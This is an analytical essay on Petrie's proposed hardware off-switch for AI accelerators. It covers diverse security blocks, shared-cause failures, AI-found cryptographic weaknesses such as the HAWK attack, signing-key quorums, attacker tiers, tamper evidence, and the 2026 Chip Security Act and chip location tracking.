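Petrie suggests making several physical layouts from the same circuit description. An attacker would then have to work out circuit edits separately for each layout. But all the layouts would perform the same logical steps, so they would share any mistake in them.

Varying the signature algorithm protects against a flaw in one algorithm, but not against a flaw in the circuit that generates nonces or the one that tracks the allowance, unless the manufacturer varies those circuits too.

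Petrie's more unusual blocks go further by removing one of the main design's assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini call this kind of approach "tailored diversity", in which designers choose each defense to be strong where another is weak. Petrie's four types rely on different things:

| Type of block | Public-key mathematics | Random numbers | A secret stored in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Yes | Yes | No |
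| No random numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetric key | No | Yes | Yes |
| No cryptography | No | Yes | Yes |

Using three types of block has an advantage over using thousands of identical ones. An attacker who could forge public-key signatures would still face the symmetric-key blocks and the blocks without cryptography, and one who could read stored secrets would still face the public-key blocks and those without cryptography.

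The four types aren't fully independent, however. Three need good random numbers. The fourth records used licenses in antifuses, and Petrie expects several blocks to share the high-voltage supply that writes to the antifuses. All four types count down an allowance and then halt part of the chip. If one team designed the circuitry that does this for every type, it could put the same mistake in all of them.

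The mix of block designs also matters. Suppose 9,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks used the main design and someone found a way to defeat it. The other 1,000 would be useless if the attacker needed only a majority, but they would keep the chip locked if the attacker needed every block and they controlled something essential. Petrie's proposed audit of the layout could therefore check that every route through the chip passes through blocks of more than one design.

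### When a signature scheme fails

A broken signature scheme would be the most far-reaching shared-cause failure. Someone who could forge the authorizer's signature could issue licenses for every block that relied on it, in any number of chips, without opening any of them. Mixing algorithms, as Petrie recommends, would limit the damage.

HAWK, a quantum-resistant scheme, was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found in 2026, that cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it while working with one researcher, who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

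HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Claude Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of finding the private key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

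If a chipmaker had already built HAWK into a tenth of the security blocks on each chip, those blocks would have stayed weaker than intended for as long as the chips were in use. But the chips would have remained locked if an attacker still had to defeat the other nine-tenths. A promising new algorithm can therefore be a sensible addition to a chip that uses several algorithms, even though it would be a poor choice as the only protection.

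Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher in Petrie's symmetric-key blocks. The attack is completely impractical even against this version, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and it doesn't threaten full AES.

The AES attack was also harder to check than the HAWK attack. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys. A chipmaker deciding which algorithms to build into a chip may have to act on claims that experts haven't finished checking.

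### Are elliptic-curve signatures still safe?

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. As of early December 2026, nobody had published an attack that breaks elliptic-curve signatures at commonly used key lengths, or officially stated that one existed. There were still good reasons to worry.

On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and named no algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't specify which cryptography, but said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US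 standards agency.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had told organizations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones, while still allowing P-384 and RSA as temporary measures. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

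Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers may call a scheme broken when an attack takes less work than it should, even if the attack is impractical. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

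This evidence is indirect, but together it makes a weakness in 256-bit curves a serious possibility, so a chip that may run for many years should not depend on such a curve alone.

### Choosing algorithms that can't change later

Petrie's blocks can't switch to a new algorithm through a software update, as websites and phones usually can, because the signature check and the public key are part of the circuit. Petrie chose this design partly to prevent anyone from putting the wrong key into a chip after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

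The warnings of December 2026 favored the opposite approach. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the measure of readiness had become the ability to change algorithms rather than trust in any one of them. Hurst advises buyers to ask, before buying, how a device could change the algorithm it uses to check its firmware, and whether that would require replacing the board.

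Fixing a hard-wired security block would mean replacing the chip. Letting owners or the authorizer update the blocks would avoid this, but attackers could then target the update system. The other option is to build several algorithms into each chip from the start and hope that at least one stays secure. Diversity of algorithms therefore matters more for an off-switch than for most products.

Post-quantum algorithms are the natural choice to pair with elliptic curves. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. But in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because all these algorithms are relatively new. Anthropic had also just published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, though Dille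 and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* that the findings were theoretical and didn't threaten current systems.

Basing blocks on different mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently if the same AI models are searching for flaws in all of it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones. But Green allowed for two exceptions. AI might undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, or we might turn out to live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which secret-key methods work but public-key encryption is impossible.

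Petrie's symmetric-key blocks would still work in Minicrypt, as would signature schemes built only from hash functions. If every hard problem that cryptography relies on became easy to solve, only the blocks without cryptography would still work. Those would be better than nothing, but they are the weakest of the four types against ordinary guessing.

### When the blocks lock out the owner

If every block has to approve before the chip can work, the chip is hard to unlock but also easy to disable by accident, because a fault in any one block can stop it. Knight and Leveson mention that extra components can make a system less reliable overall. They describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. This is safe for the passengers, but a fault in either program can stop the trains.

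If each chip had 10,000 blocks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that blocked legitimate use, about 10,000 of every million chips would lock out their owners. Factory testing would catch many faulty blocks before the chips were sold, but faults that appear after months of use would be more troublesome.

If a chip could tolerate one faulty block, lockouts would become about 200 times rarer, because the chance of two or more faults at the same fault rate is only about one in 20,000. An attacker would still have to defeat 9,999 of the 10,000 blocks. However, the chip would need some way to work around the faulty block, and that workaround would need guarding too.

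Spare capacity can't protect the owner from a fault that all the blocks share. If a design mistake made every block reject valid licenses after a certain date, every chip would stop at about the same time. Using more types of block makes this more likely, because each new design could contain such a mistake. If each design had a 1% chance of containing one, a chip with four designs would have about a 4% chance of stopping this way, unless it could work without one of its types. The designer has to balance protection from attackers with the risk of stopping thousands of honest owners' chips.

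### Which of the proposal's defenses have been tested

Petrie's strongest reply to the worry that more blocks give attackers more targets is that the main design stores no secret. An attacker gains nothing by reading 1,000 copies of a public key, so the 63% in the example falls to zero. This follows from how public-key signatures work and needs no laboratory test. The argument doesn't apply to the two types of block that store secrets, so each block of those types needs its own secret.

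An attacker can still bypass a block that stores no secret. Buhren and Krachenfels got past AMD's check of a public key without learning any secret. Petrie argues that the attacker would have to do something like this in thousands of separate places. The reasoning is good, but in the closest public test, redundancy in the RP2350 meant that Hextree had to cause two errors instead of one, and the attack still worked fairly reliably. Nobody has published a test of a chip on which an attacker would have to cause thousands.

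The claim that editing the circuits would probably break the chip is plausible but untested for this design. A test would have to measure how often an edit damages a leading AI chip and whether the risk falls as the attacker gains practice.

A shared-cause failure is even harder to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that an attack has less than a 1% chance of finding one, a manufacturer would need to see about 300 independent attacks fail. Expert attacks are too expensive to run that many, and they are rarely independent. Infineon's chips passed about 80 evaluations while containing the flaw that Roche eventually found.

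Knight and Leveson recommended following the practice of hardware designers, who look for ways their backup systems could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. Makers of security blocks could begin with small test chips containing a few blocks of each type, and check whether a method that defeats one type also helps defeat the others.

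## Attack budgets, signing keys and adoption in 2026

The main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a covert group with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on unlocking each one, more than the tens of thousands of dollars a leading AI accelerator costs.

Few people would attack a locked chip if they could buy one that already worked. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 25,000 accelerators. The attack makes sense only for a group that can't get enough working chips any other way, perhaps because all new chips have an off-switch and the authorizer won't license them. The group would also have to get hold of the locked chips. If it paid full price for 10,000 of them, it would have $600 million of its billion left for the attack, or $60,000 per chip.

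### One discovery or 10,000 separate jobs

An average of $100,000 per chip can describe two very different attacks. In the first, the group spends the whole billion on finding a flaw that then unlocks any chip for free. In the second, it spends $10 million on developing a method and $99,000 on applying it to each chip. Both cost a billion dollars for 10,000 chips, but not for other numbers:

| Chips unlocked | One expensive discovery | Expensive work on every chip |
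|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | About $20 million |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | About $99 billion |

The first attack would be much worse for the authorizer, because if it succeeded, it would leave every chip unprotected. The second would let someone unlock a hundred chips fairly cheaply, which Petrie would accept, but unlocking a million would be unaffordable. An off-switch therefore needs to make each chip expensive to unlock, and an average cost doesn't show whether it does.

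High development costs are also a poor defense against a group this rich. Ledger Donjon's laser laboratory was among the more expensive published setups, and a billion dollars would pay for 4,000 of them. Equipment has been getting cheaper.

Thousands of blocks should raise an attacker's cost per chip. An attacker who had to edit 10,000 blocks separately on a budget of $100,000 per chip could spend $10 on each block. A university laboratory may rent out a focused ion beam for about $200 an hour, so $10 would buy three minutes. At three minutes per block, each chip would take 500 hours, and 10,000 chips would require about 570 instruments running day and night for a year. An instrument precise enough for a modern accelerator would probably cost more to rent.

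This supports Petrie's claim that circuit editing would be very hard to do on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to find a shared-cause failure.

### Three tiers of attacker

A billion-dollar group is only one of the opponents an off-switch might face. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and complains that people often treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. The paper divides attackers into three tiers:

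| Tier | Who they are | Likely attacks | What the defense has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding license fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the license check | Make an attack cost more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-resourced private groups in permissive countries | Side channels and voltage faults on selected chips | Make an attack cost more than compliance |
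| 3 | Governments with specialized chip laboratories | Circuit editing, reverse engineering, backdoors added during design or manufacture | Make sure an attack leaves evidence |

Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can, in principle, handle the first tier. In the second tier, physical attacks become realistic on selected chips, but not on an industrial scale. Governments can do almost anything to a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to edit thousands one by one. The greater danger from a government is a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run.

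Petrie's covert group is hard to place in this scheme. It is private, which puts it in the second tier, but it wants to work on an industrial scale and could afford much of what a government laboratory has.

Ansari is also less optimistic than Petrie about the blocks themselves. They are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary, and 40,000 transistors per block seems barely enough once a designer adds glitch detectors and protection against side channels. For international agreements, Ansari favors another design that Petrie helped develop, which puts one enforcement processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone broke in, the processor could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of blocks, but it brings back the single point of failure that the blocks were meant to remove.

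The point about side channels doesn't apply to the main block design, which stores no secret, but the point about glitch detectors does.

### Resisting tampering or revealing it

Ansari argues that tamper resistance can be useful without being perfect. Companies and private groups will mostly comply if getting around the hardware costs more than complying. A government that attacks its own chips should have to fear that inspectors will find evidence, as they might under the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for nuclear material. That evidence could be damage to a chip or a mismatch with a registry of where chips should be.

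This can work well when inspectors have access to the chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has tampered with 10,000 of them. If tampering always leaves a trace that inspectors can recognize, checking 44 chips at random gives them a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the company had tampered with only 100, inspectors would need to check about 4,600 for the same chance. Large-scale cheating, the kind Petrie most wants to prevent, is therefore much easier to catch.

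Evidence is much less useful when the chips are in a thief's hidden data center. A registry could show that the chips were missing, but they would keep working.

The comparison with the cost of compliance also leaves out groups that the authorizer has refused to license. A company that would rather avoid a fee can still pay it, but these groups have no lawful alternative to an attack. They will compare the cost of an attack with what the computing is worth to them, which may be far more than the price of the chips.

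O'Gara and colleagues say that robust defenses against tampering are essential and may have to withstand even state-level attackers, because powerful AI models could give some people a strong incentive to evade the controls.

Kulp and colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2024 report for RAND, a US research organization. As Ansari quotes them, they wrote that more research was needed to make sure such mechanisms stay secure when an adversary physically possesses them. They also wrote that the existing security features of Nvidia's H100 don't protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack.

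Tamper evidence may be enough for a declared data center whose owner expects inspections and has a business to lose, but an off-switch meant for stolen chips has to resist tampering.

### The key behind every license

A thief with the authorizer's private key could license any number of chips. Each chip has the matching public key in its circuitry, so the authorizer couldn't stop the thief by switching to a new key.

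Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock all of them. For a million chips, the authorizer would need 100 keys to keep each batch to 10,000. Each new key would require changing part of the pattern used to make the chips, which would add to the cost.

Losing the key could be as damaging as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could issue licenses and the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But every backup is another copy that could be stolen, so Petrie also recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key.

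Some invented figures show how a quorum helps. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of letting a thief copy their key, or their share of it, and a separate 10% chance of losing it. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Thief can issue licenses | Nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Five keyholders, any one can sign | 41% | 0.001% |
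| Five keyholders, any three must cooperate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five keyholders, all must cooperate | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five makes both disasters unlikely. As with the security blocks, this depends on the keyholders failing independently. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in certified hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that sign messages without revealing the key. If all five keyholders bought the same model, one flaw might expose all five keys.

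An attacker may be able to forge signatures even if the signing key never leaves its hardware module. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) covers a September 2026 result in which researchers led by UC San Diego did this. Their technique is practical against 1,024-bit RSA keys, a length that was already deprecated.

An intruder might also take over the computer that tells the module what to sign, instead of attacking the module itself. A million chips might need 23,000 signatures a second, or nearly 70,000 if three parties had to sign each license, which is too many for people to check by hand. The members of a quorum would probably approve a list of customers and leave the signing to software. They would have to protect the list and the software as carefully as the keys.

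Ansari reports that nobody has prototyped a related idea, in which several parties would jointly approve large training runs. One open question is what should happen when a party doesn't respond. Designers of an off-switch would need a good answer, because the chips stop when no new licenses arrive.

### Trusting the factory

Having many blocks also helps little against someone who can secretly change the design before manufacture. Petrie wants inspectors to take apart a sample of finished chips to catch such changes.

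The fewer chips contain the change, the more the inspectors would have to take apart. Suppose a factory secretly altered 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1%. Inspectors would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $40,000 each, they would destroy $12 million worth of chips, before paying for the imaging. If the factory had altered every chip, examining one might be enough.

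Both figures depend on inspectors recognizing the change when they see it, which may be difficult in a chip with 80 billion transistors. The inspectors would also have to choose the sample themselves, since a dishonest factory would offer them only unaltered chips.

Blocks that store secrets also require trust in the facility that writes those secrets into the chips. The facility could keep a copy, and images of the finished circuits would not reveal that. Petrie says outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of the chips' design, manufacture and key loading.

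### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the company best placed to build such a chip, has opposed the idea. In an August 2025 blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would exploit it. He cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the authorities a backdoor and turned out to have serious weaknesses. He also rejected the comparison with remotely erasing a phone, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

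The warning about hackers is only partly right for Petrie's design. A license can only add to a block's allowance, so a thief with the signing key could unlock chips, much as if they had no off-switch, but couldn't use the key to turn them off. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or cut owners off from the authorizer until their licenses ran out. Backups and longer licenses make such a shutdown less likely, but a chip without an off-switch avoids the risk entirely and can't lock out its owner by accident.

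Some processors already have functions that depend on a license. According to Ansari, the RAND report compared offline licensing to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to a processor's features. In the scheme RAND described, a GPU with an expired license would fall to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a commercial reason for chipmakers to cooperate. If the US government could see where chips were and deactivate any that reached a forbidden country, it might not need to extend export controls to the countries that smugglers use as intermediaries, and chipmakers could keep selling there. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before they relaxed existing controls.

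Nvidia's point about control is harder to rebut. A foreign customer would depend on an authorizer that might answer to another government. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because such a power would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, leverage that many others would reject. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might make the system more acceptable, but Ansari says nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

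### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was close to passing in early December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, as House and Senate leaders already had. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it hadn't released the final text of this one, so the details could still change.

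Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the same day. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

A House committee passed a version of the act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the chips it covers that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to check whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The requirement wouldn't apply to chips that stayed in the United States.

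Under the bill, a mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of these would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

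The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

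Nvidia has since moved some way toward tracking. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia presented this as a way to help combat smuggling, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date and cites an estimate from the research center CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

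### Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop it

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing the chip's signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

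A smuggler could keep the chip offline. The authorities would know from the missing replies that something was wrong, but the chip would keep computing, whereas one of Petrie's chips would stop when its allowance ran out.

Signed location replies also require the chip to hold an attestation key, which an owner might extract. The main security block design doesn't have this weakness, but the location check is closer to becoming law.

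A chip could combine the two ideas. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if it couldn't verify its location. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that license before the chip could connect. The bill would be much closer to Petrie's proposal, although firmware might be able to make the check.

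Thousands of security blocks would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough. If work had started in December 2026, the hardware would have reached that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The March version of the Chip Security Act requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so it does not cover these blocks, because nobody has built one yet.
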